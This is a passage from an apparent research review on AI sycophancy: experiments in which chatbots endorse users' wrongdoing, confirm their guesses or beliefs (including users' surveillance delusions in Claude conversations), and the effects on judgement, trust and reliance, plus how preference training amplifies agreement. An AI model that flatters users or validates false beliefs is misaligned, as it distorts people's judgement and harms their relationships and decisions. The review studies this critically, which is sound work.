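The researchers gave three sets of messages to 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They used another language model to judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or was considering. They report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

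The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, averaged across three sets of prompts. In the first set, 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 points more often on average. The second set was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and others vote on whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts. The human figure was zero because the researchers chose only posts where the vote went against the writer. The third set was 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47%. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49.

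For the advice requests and the harmful acts, these rates exclude replies that took no clear position. The typical model took a clear position on only about 1,432 of the harmful acts, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the harmful acts it was given. Reddit votes can also be wrong, although Cheng and colleagues say their result holds when paid online workers are the judges instead.

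### Endorsement and disapproval

In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit posts. Voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the voters. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

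In a third experiment, 800 people each recalled a quarrel from their own life and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The endorsing chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

The table shows how people who got endorsement differed from people who got disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale and as a percentage.

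| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

People also preferred the adviser that endorsed them. In the live chat, they were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. They trusted its competence and integrity more, by single-digit percentages, and rated its answers as better.

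These results are mostly ratings and intentions. The messages participants wrote are closer to behaviour, and 75% of them contained an apology or admission of fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one. One reason may be that endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

A machine-like endorsement affected participants' view of the dispute about as much as a warm one. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI than when told it came from a person, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Labelling AI advice is therefore unlikely to solve this problem by itself. Tone does seem to matter in other settings. In the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers from a warm chatbot than from a neutral one.

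The live chat is more realistic than the imagined disputes, but it is weaker evidence of distorted judgement. Nobody had ruled on the participants' own quarrels, so some of them may have been in the right. The disapproving chatbot could have distorted those people's judgement by persuading them to apologise for something that wasn't their fault. The imagined disputes had a vote to compare people's judgement with, but participants had no relationship at stake.

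### Compared with what?

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. The percentages in the table imply that people's belief that they were right averaged about 4.2 out of 7 after the disapproving chat and 5.2 after the endorsing one. Endorsement caused the whole difference if people who talked to nobody would have averaged 4.2, but if they would have averaged 5.2, it had no effect and disapproval made people less sure they were right. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, so it didn't test the suggestion that users may end up worse off than if they had never asked.

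The comparison is still useful for someone who would otherwise ask a frank friend. If the tenant's friend would have told her that the scratches were her fault, a chatbot that took her side would probably leave her surer of herself and less willing to settle.

Cheng and colleagues say a neutral baseline was hard to create because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, got around this by using a second model call to strip validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, who worked on the earlier experiments, also worked on this project.

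In a footnote, Ibrahim and colleagues report an experiment in which 1,099 people discussed conflict scenarios with a chatbot. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral version did, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This weakens the idea that agreeable answers turn users against the people in their lives.

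This result doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because blaming the other person is different from feeling right or being unwilling to apologise. In another of the team's experiments, people felt clearly more validated by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one (d = 0.73), so they could tell the two apart even if the neutral one also seemed approving. Some of the gap that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore come from the effect of disapproval. The same team's three-week study also suggests this, since users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of a neutral one.

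### Examples that fit the guess

Batista and Griffiths's number game had a clearer baseline, because some participants received examples unrelated to their guesses. Suppose a player sees 2-4-6 and guesses that the numbers go up by two. A chatbot that fits its examples to her guess might show her 8-10-12. She takes this as support, although it fits the true rule, that all three numbers are even, just as well. A chatbot that gives examples that contradict her guess might show her 2-8-14. These numbers go up by six, so she has to drop her guess and look for something else the sequences have in common.

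Examples like 8-10-12 can mislead even a player who reasons perfectly, as a smaller version of the game shows. Suppose it uses only the even numbers from 2 to 20, and players consider two rules equally likely: the true one, "any three even numbers", and a narrower one, "even numbers going up by two". The true rule allows 1,000 sequences, counting those that repeat a number, and the narrower rule allows eight.

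Half the players guess the narrower rule, and the chatbot shows each of them one of the eight sequences that fit it. Each player calculates that the narrower rule had a 1 in 8 chance of producing that exact sequence and the true rule a 1 in 1,000 chance, so she goes from 50% to more than 99% sure of the wrong rule. The other half guess the true rule and see one of the 1,000 sequences that fit it, which nearly always rules out the narrower rule. Averaged over all the players, belief in the true rule is still 50%, as it was before anyone saw an example.

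Players who guess wrong err only in treating the chatbot's example as independent evidence. If the chatbot had ignored the players' guesses and picked from the 1,000 sequences at random, more than 99% of players would have found the true rule after one example.

The experiment compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to confirm players' guesses, and the two had similar effects. The rule was found by 8.4% of players with the confirming chatbot and 5.9% with the ordinary one. Players' confidence rose by 9.5 points out of 100 with the confirming chatbot, not significantly more than with the ordinary one. With a third version that tried to disprove players' guesses, 14.1% found the rule and confidence fell by 20.6 points.

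Batista and Griffiths call the ordinary and confirming chatbots statistically equivalent, but they counted any difference in discovery rates below 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. That margin is generous, since they treat the 8.2-point difference between the ordinary and disconfirming chatbots as a real effect. The evidence is stronger for confidence, which rose with both the ordinary and the confirming chatbot and fell sharply when the examples were random.

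The choice of examples, rather than praise, was probably what made people do worse. Another group used a chatbot that was told to validate their thinking enthusiastically but given no instructions about which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the rate with the ordinary chatbot. If the examples were the problem, a chatbot that never complimented its users could still mislead them by showing them only cases that fit what they already think.

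Agreement can also hinder people in more practical work. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2026) in which sycophantic help made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions in a technical task.

### Political opinions and one-sided searches

According to Batista and Griffiths, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent, more empathetic and "better than average" afterwards. Much like the participants in the quarrel experiments, they rated the sycophantic replies as higher quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

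The researchers had told that chatbot to be sycophantic, and the results for ordinary chatbots are less worrying. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on people's attitudes to four highly polarised issues. The inflated self-ratings may also be an unreliable finding. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of a sycophantic chatbot did not rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person than users of a neutral one did.

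A search engine can also return what people want to hear. Batista and Griffiths describe work by Leung and Urminsky (2025), who found that people often type searches that lean one way, such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". The engine returns pages that match, and the searcher's belief grows stronger. People don't notice this slant or correct for it. If the tenant types "landlord illegally keeping deposit", she will mostly find pages about landlords who broke the law.

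Agreeableness can therefore explain why people do worse with chatbots than with search only if chatbots are worse in this respect. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) found that people asked more one-sided questions in conversational search than in conventional web search, especially when the chatbot shared their opinion. This is the most direct evidence that people are more drawn to agreement in a chat. But a one-sided question doesn't always lead to a worse judgement, since a good answer can bring in the other side.

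The experiments on quarrels and on the number game show that agreement can affect people's judgement. They had no group that used a search engine, so they can't show that the same people would have done better with one.

### Better decisions from a sycophantic chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions people made with and without a chatbot. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 people in the United States ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to send to a stranger, how to divide savings between a safe account and a fund, and what tax someone owed. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chose straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes first. One version of the chatbot had ordinary instructions, and the other was also told to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

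The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Some 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it tended to agree with users and flatter them in all 30 tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann compared its opening replies with those of 54 other models and found it about as sycophantic as the average.

People nevertheless moved away from their first leaning after talking to the sycophantic chatbot. The choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. In the seven tasks that had a right answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82.3% predicted the opposite, that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

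A chatbot can flatter people and still inform them, as a conversation about paid counting work suggests. One participant was leaning towards signing up for more jobs. The chatbot agreed that this could raise his earnings, but added that repetitive tasks can feel longer than people expect and suggested that he time himself on one first. He might not have thought of that drawback. A person who leans one way has probably already considered the arguments for it, so even a few arguments on the other side can matter more than many that repeat what he knows.

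Sycophancy still had drawbacks. In the version with the extra line, 77.3% of the considerations supported the user's side, and people who used it ended up about as far apart as people who had no chat. It also reduced errors by less than the ordinary version did, though the difference was not always significant, and it made people more certain of their choices. This is a milder form of the result in the number game, where people became surer without becoming more accurate.

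The experiment is good evidence that current chatbots can help people decide better than they would alone, even when the chatbots lean towards the user. Its main measure, how far people move away from their first leaning, is harder to interpret, because moving away is an improvement only if the leaning was too strong, and 23 of the 30 tasks had no objectively right answer. The tasks also gave people little reason to defend themselves. It is less embarrassing to correct a tax estimate than to admit being wrong about a quarrel, which may mean owing an apology. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy might do more harm where people's identity or pride is involved.

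Their results and those of Cheng and colleagues could both be right, for either of two reasons. Agreement may be more harmful in quarrels than in economic decisions. Or it may be harmful only compared with honest disapproval, in which case users of an agreeable chatbot would be no worse off than people who consult no one. Telling which explanation is right would require an experiment on real quarrels in which one group consults no one and, ideally, another searches the web.

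### Does agreement earn trust?

People in the quarrel experiments trusted the endorsing chatbot more than the disapproving one, but endorsement may have raised their trust or disapproval may have lowered it. Naveed and Fain separated the two effects by comparing an ordinary assistant with more and less agreeable versions of it, all running on GPT-5.4-mini. The less agreeable version, labelled "objective", had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. The two more agreeable versions had instructions to be sycophantic, one mildly and the other strongly.

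The versions answered neutral knowledge questions about equally well. But when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version still gave the right one 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

Each of 200 people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the versions. They gave the objective version an average of 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one, and also found it less respectful and less satisfying. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures.

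For the user loop, this suggests that agreement mainly protects trust. Ordinary assistants already agree with users a great deal, so they may keep trust that a more accurate assistant would lose. The experiment doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no right answers and participants never saw the accuracy tests. Participants may also have disliked the objective version's manner more than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both.

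It also found little sign of distorted judgement. People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions with each version. They lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the ordinary one, though the overall difference between the versions was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests. In a separate experiment, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on two emails. A language model graded their final drafts as equally good whichever version they used.

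Other studies also suggest that beyond a certain point, people don't want more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. These results are compatible because the neutral chatbot in the second study lacked even the validating language that ordinary assistants use. People seem to want about as much agreement as ordinary assistants already give.

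### When flattery lowers trust

Some users notice when a chatbot flatters them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit posts in which ChatGPT users described how they detected its flattery, for instance by proposing bad business ideas, which it approved. Some lost trust in it, while others, often people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, wanted the affirmation. People who post about flattery have already noticed it, so these posts can't show how many users never notice it.

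Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested whether flattery makes agreement look fake. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides, and either complimented them or stayed formal. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

| Chatbot's manner | Adopted the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
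|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the chatbot seem more authentic when its tone was neutral, but less authentic when it also complimented them. Lower perceived authenticity was associated with lower trust. This fits the idea that people become suspicious when an adviser both praises them and comes round to their view. An assistant that agrees without complimenting may therefore win more trust, and users who watch only for praise would miss the flattery.

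However, the effect on trust was indirect, estimated by Sun and Wang from the statistical link between authenticity and trust. But compliments also raised trust by making the chatbot feel more like a person. Participants barely noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81. The experiment is better evidence that agreement can look insincere than that flattery lowers trust overall.

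Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, found a larger drop on factual questions such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half of the 100 participants were given standard ChatGPT, and half were given a version built to agree with whatever they said. Participants answered each question on their own, then gave a final answer after a chance to consult the chatbot, which was required for the first question and optional for the next two. Of the people with standard ChatGPT, 94% used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 58% of those with the agreeable version.

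Carro made her chatbot exaggeratedly agreeable, and she acknowledges that people might not notice subtler sycophancy. Half the participants also saw the correct answer after each question. Among users of the agreeable chatbot, reported trust fell significantly only in this half, so discovering errors may have caused much of the drop. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, too, reliance fell only when people could see the assistant's mistakes.

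Among the people who didn't see the correct answers, 16 followed the agreeable chatbot on all three questions, and 15 of them said afterwards that its answers were neither reliable nor accurate. They didn't have to change their answers to follow it, since it only repeated what they had already said. Still, this shows that distrust doesn't always stop people from going along with a chatbot, especially when it tells them they were right.

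If the user loop works as the argument describes, trust should rise most in the people whose judgement suffers most. The closest evidence is from Cheng and colleagues' experiment with human and AI labels. Endorsement made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, especially if they saw the adviser as more objective. Perhaps people are easier to mislead when they think an adviser is impartial. Or perhaps those who already felt they were in the right thought the adviser was objective because it agreed with them.

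## Does reliance on agreeable AI grow with use?

If dependence reinforces itself, people who use an agreeable chatbot should rely on it more in the third week than in the first, and the difference in reliance between them and people who use a less agreeable one should grow. A study of a single conversation can't show this. Several recent trials have followed people for five days to four weeks, and one study has examined a year of ratings from users of the chatbot Claude.

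Suppose researchers measure every week how inclined people are to turn to their chatbot for advice, and users of an agreeable chatbot score higher than users of a neutral one. If the gap between the two groups stays the same, it is harder to interpret than if it widens. This table shows three invented patterns for the gap, in points on a rating scale.

| Pattern | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Eventually |
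|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time shift | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Loop that dies down (each increase is a quarter of the last) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Loop that keeps going (each increase is as large as the last) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Keeps rising |

A feedback loop that soon dies down looks just like a one-time shift, and the difference hardly matters to users because their reliance stops growing either way. The more alarming claim, that agreeable chatbots make people rely on them more and more, is true only if the loop keeps going.

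### Three weeks of personal advice

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues addresses this question most directly because it varied how much the chatbot agreed with users. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, choosing from 16 personal topics. The topics involved questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could do some harm.

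Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to close friends and family. They favoured friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, which is a small effect (d = 0.19). If you picked one person at random from each group, the user of the sycophantic chatbot would lean more towards AI about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if sycophancy made no difference.

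Ibrahim and colleagues then looked for what might explain the shift. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted statistically for 59% of it, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and feeling good afterwards for 34%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the explanations overlap. Feeling more certain did not account for the shift. One premise of the six-step argument is that people return to an agreeable chatbot because they think it has good judgement, but these people seem to have been drawn to it because it made them feel understood. However, the researchers randomised which chatbot people used, not how they felt about it, so feeling understood may not have caused the shift. Someone who likes her chatbot for another reason may report both that it understands her and that she would ask it again.

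Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 vs. 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20). Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judge their friends against the chatbot. Users of the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. For users of the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

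The user loop also requires people to have less contact with anyone who might correct them. In a shorter experiment by the same team, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel that they had discussed their problem enough (d = 0.26), which might lead them to skip talking to a friend. Yet people in the three-week trial spent about as much time with others whichever of the two chatbots they used (d = -0.03). This counts against withdrawal from other people, but time is a crude measure of correction, because the tenant could still see her sister every Sunday and not mention the deposit.

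### What grew and what stayed the same

The shift towards asking the chatbot appeared early and persisted for all three weeks. This looks more like a one-time shift than the gradual growth suggested by Ibrahim and colleagues' abstract, where they write that users "became nearly as likely" to seek advice from sycophantic AI as from close others. A feedback loop that weakens over time is also possible. The published p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way on the 0.37, so the trial could easily have missed a small increase between the first week and the third.

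| Measure | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Over three weeks | What it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for asking AI over close others | Stronger | Shifted early, then persisted | One-time shift |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Stronger | Rose in both groups, faster with the sycophantic chatbot | Partly a loop |
| Finding the conversation helpful | Stronger | Flat or slightly down | One-time shift |
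| Intention to act on the advice | Stronger | Flat or slightly down | One-time shift |
| Certainty about one's own view | No significant difference | Flat or slightly down | Neither |

Of these measures, intention to act on the advice is the closest to reliance, and it did not grow. Only the feeling of being understood grew, and it also grew a little with the neutral chatbot, so agreement can't be the whole cause.

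Repeated use alone may make people warm to a chatbot. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Only some of the chatbots had personal information about the user. How competent, useful and close people found the chatbot depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it had their information. In a trial of chatbots that coached people to exercise, *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) found that perceptions of the chatbot improved modestly with repeated use, while an empathetic manner made no consistent difference.

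Feeling understood rose faster with the sycophantic chatbot, which also raises a problem for the loop. If feeling understood makes people prefer AI for advice, the preference gap should have widened too, but Ibrahim and colleagues don't report that it did. Either the extra rise was too small to matter, or feeling understood affects the preference less than the 59% suggests.

The trial's design could also have hidden a loop in which reliance on the chatbot reinforces itself. Participants had four conversations a week whatever they thought of the chatbot, so someone who grew fond of it could not use it more within the trial. The fixed schedule could have hidden declining use too, because someone who got bored had to continue or lose part of the bonus.

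The researchers also wiped the chatbot's memory after each conversation. This matters because a model may agree more when it has information about the user, according to *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an MIT EECS article about a study of long-term use. An assistant that remembers its user could therefore become more sycophantic with use, even if the user's habits never changed.

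### The group without a chatbot

We can only tell whether an agreeable chatbot leaves users worse off than having none by comparing them with people who had no chatbot. The trial included such a group, but it can't provide this comparison for the main result, because the weekly question about advice asked people about the chatbot they had been given.

The no-AI group took only the first and last surveys, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues list social satisfaction among the questions they asked weekly or after each session. They report no social satisfaction figure for that group. The difference between 5.51 and 5.70 could therefore mean that the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction, that the neutral one raised it, or both. The paper's title, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, implies that the sycophantic chatbot lowered it.

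Before and after the trial, all participants also answered questions about how well other people understood them, how open they were to being wrong, and how they compared with the average person. The main article reports no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots on any of these three measures, and gives no comparison with the no-AI group on them either.

The trial also couldn't show which kind of chatbot people would have picked, because it assigned them one. In the team's choice study, people had only three exchanges with each unlabelled version, and 54.6% then picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, while people who picked the challenging version were more likely to call its advice objective. People chose only once, so the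 study can't show whether the preference for the sycophantic version grows or fades with use.

### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

A person can come to want something more while enjoying it less, as some heavy gamblers do. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether this happens with chatbots. In it, 2,028 adults in the UK talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of Llama 3.1, which ranged from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking". The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in a continuing relationship.

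To make these versions, the researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour. As the model wrote, they added this direction to its activity, multiplied by a number between -1 and 1 to control the strength of the behaviour. The trial is only indirect evidence about agreement, because relationship-seeking differs from sycophancy. A chatbot can be warm and still disagree with users, or flatter them in a formal tone.

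People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones, but the difference shrank from 11 points out of 100 in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. People found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

Some signs of wanting moved in the opposite direction. Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose with every version, though faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so they may have been reacting to the ending more than growing steadily more attached.

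Participants in the month-long trial who talked to a relationship-seeking version also said they were 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate trial of 1,506 people who had just one conversation, the version they talked to made no significant difference to this likelihood a month later. Together, these trials are the best randomised evidence that repeated use can build demand, although they concern companionship rather than advice.

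Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood over the month. Their ratings fell by 1.7 points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Ibrahim and colleagues found that feeling understood increased over three weeks. The results may differ because Ibrahim and colleagues' participants discussed personal dilemmas with GPT-4o, whereas half of Kirk and colleagues' participants discussed British politics with a less capable model. Together, the studies suggest that feeling understood does not always grow with use.

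Kirk and colleagues also measured reliance, which they defined as wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice or using its information. Making the chatbot relationship-seeking raised reliance by only 2.7 points out of 100. The topic had a larger effect, with people assigned to emotional topics scoring 7.2 points higher than people assigned to politics in the first week and 10.1 points higher in the fourth. This is the clearest growth in any of these trials, but it came from changing the topic, not from making the chatbot friendlier. The gap could also have grown because people got tired of discussing politics, since conversations about government policy give them less to act on.

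The researchers also sorted people by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell. They classed the 23% who wanted the AI more but liked it less over time as showing signs of dependency. That is lower than the roughly 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, given that 68% of all participants wanted it more and 41% liked it less. Wanting and liking therefore tended to move together. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more showed the dependency pattern.

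Moderately relationship-seeking versions of the AI scored highest for both appeal and attachment, and the most intense version put people off. This fits the finding in the shorter experiments on sycophancy that people want agreement only up to a point.

### Heavy users

In the trials by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, the researchers decided how often people talked to the chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days but let them continue for as long as they liked. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

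People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. These are correlations, because nobody assigned people to heavy use. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but it doesn't account for changes during the month. For example, someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT for longer, without either causing the other.

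Time with the chatbot hardly changed over the four weeks, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. If reliance strongly reinforced itself in users, that time should have grown. However, participants may have treated the task as a chore, since those who used text averaged 4.4 minutes, less than the minimum. A few people used the chatbot far more, averaging up to 28 minutes a day, and the overall average could hide growth in their use.

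Fang and colleagues also report that voice users were less emotionally dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. This is weaker evidence than a randomised result because it compares different kinds of people. The engaging voice led people to talk for longer, so someone who used it for six minutes a day was typical, while someone who typed for six minutes a day was unusually keen. Tamai and Dan (2026), in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, describe the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions, only links with heavier voluntary use.

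Tamai and Dan simulated 20 students who could take their worries to an AI. In all ten simulated classrooms, students with an affirming AI became more dependent on AI than students with no AI. But in the program, a student's dependence score is also the probability that she will choose the AI over a friend or over keeping the worry to herself, so they assumed that dependence increases use. Without an AI, dependence can only fall. The simulation shows how a loop might spread through a class, but Tamai and Dan state clearly that it doesn't measure effects on real users.

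### How Claude users rated distorting conversations

The trials all placed people in an artificial routine. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use by examining 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used language models to flag conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, or to let Claude make a moral judgement or a personal decision for them, such as what to write to an ex-partner. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't see whether any harm followed.

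Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software.

Many of the conversations that distorted reality looked like a loop in which users asked Claude to confirm a belief, Claude did, and they built on the belief and asked again. In one cluster, users started by suspecting that someone was watching them and ended with elaborate stories of coordinated surveillance. Claude distorted users' views of reality more often through sycophantic validation than in any other way, including inventing facts. In most clusters, the distortion increased as the conversation went on. Nobody knows what these users would have come to believe without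 Claude, since some may have arrived with an already growing delusion. Conversations in which users handed over moral judgements or decisions mostly stayed at the same level.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. This was true in every subject area, so a tendency to rate coding help more harshly than personal advice doesn't fully explain it.

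Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation better than average, but those who had acted against their own values on Claude's advice rated it much worse. This fits the claim that errors lower trust only when people notice them. The second result is partly true by definition, though, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret, and a person who writes "it wasn't me" about a message Claude drafted is unlikely to give the conversation a thumbs up.

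These ratings show whether users approved of one conversation, not whether they came back. Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next. They found that flagged conversations became more common among the rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the highest-risk subjects. This could reflect growing reliance, but it could also mean that more vulnerable people had started using Claude or rating it, or that newer models behaved differently. As models improve, people also have fewer plain failures to complain about, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings even if nobody's habits changed.

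### Accuracy and reliance together

None of these studies tracked both how accurate people's judgements were and how much they relied on the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues used personal dilemmas that mostly have no right answer. Kirk and colleagues and Fang and colleagues measured attachment and wellbeing. Akbulut and colleagues tested overreliance by seeing whether people would accept an AI's impossible suggestions for using a household item, but they did this only once, after the fifth day, so they couldn't measure whether overreliance grew. Harmful dependence could therefore have grown in any of these trials without the researchers being able to detect it.

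Research on AI that gives recommendations comes closer. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes studies of repeated legal decisions in which trust rose and fell with the AI's accuracy and the timing of its errors. It also cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time even though they recognised its flaws. Such studies examine whether people rely on the AI when they should, but don't test whether people's own reasoning gets worse. The trials that took a chatbot away did test unaided performance, but only after a short period of use.

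How trust changes also depends on whether people find out that the AI was wrong. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work by Lu and Yin showing that when people get little feedback on an AI's performance, they fall back on rules of thumb that can lead them to rely on it too much or too little. Trust may therefore keep rising, but it doesn't have to, even among people who never see a correct answer. A three-wave survey, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), found that people rated AI as more reliable over time but also drew finer distinctions about when to trust it. The survey had only 21 to 36 respondents per wave, too few to settle the question.

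A better test would randomly assign people to use either an agreeable chatbot or a neutral one for the first month. For the next few months, everyone would face questions with known answers and could choose between both chatbots and a search engine. If reliance on agreeable answers reinforces itself, people who started with the agreeable chatbot should use it more and more compared with the others, and get more questions wrong than they would by searching. If their extra use faded once they could choose, the first month would have created only a temporary habit.

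## Do training and business incentives make assistants more agreeable?

Users' preference for agreement can make each new version of a model more agreeable, even for people who would rather be told when they are wrong. Whether this happens depends on how developers train the model.

Developers first train a model to predict the text in an enormous collection of writing. They then train it on examples of good answers to requests, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, preference training, people compare answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these choices how to score any answer. Developers then train the assistant to give answers that score well, while limiting how much it can differ from the earlier version. Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the choices.

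An assistant can learn to flatter people without anyone intending it. If raters choose agreeable answers slightly more often than equally good answers that disagree, the reward model scores agreement slightly higher, and training makes the assistant agree more.

### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process mathematically. (RLHF is "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the best-known form of preference training.) In an idealised version, the trained assistant gives answer *y* to request *x* with a probability proportional to

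*π*(*y* | *x*) × exp(*β* × *r*(*x*, *y*))

where *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of that answer before preference training, *r* is its score, and *β* is how hard the developer trains for high scores.

Suppose agreeing answers win a share *w* of their comparisons with answers that correct the user, and answers of each kind are otherwise alike. Training with a standard reward model then multiplies the odds of agreement by *w*/(1 − *w*) raised to the power *β*.

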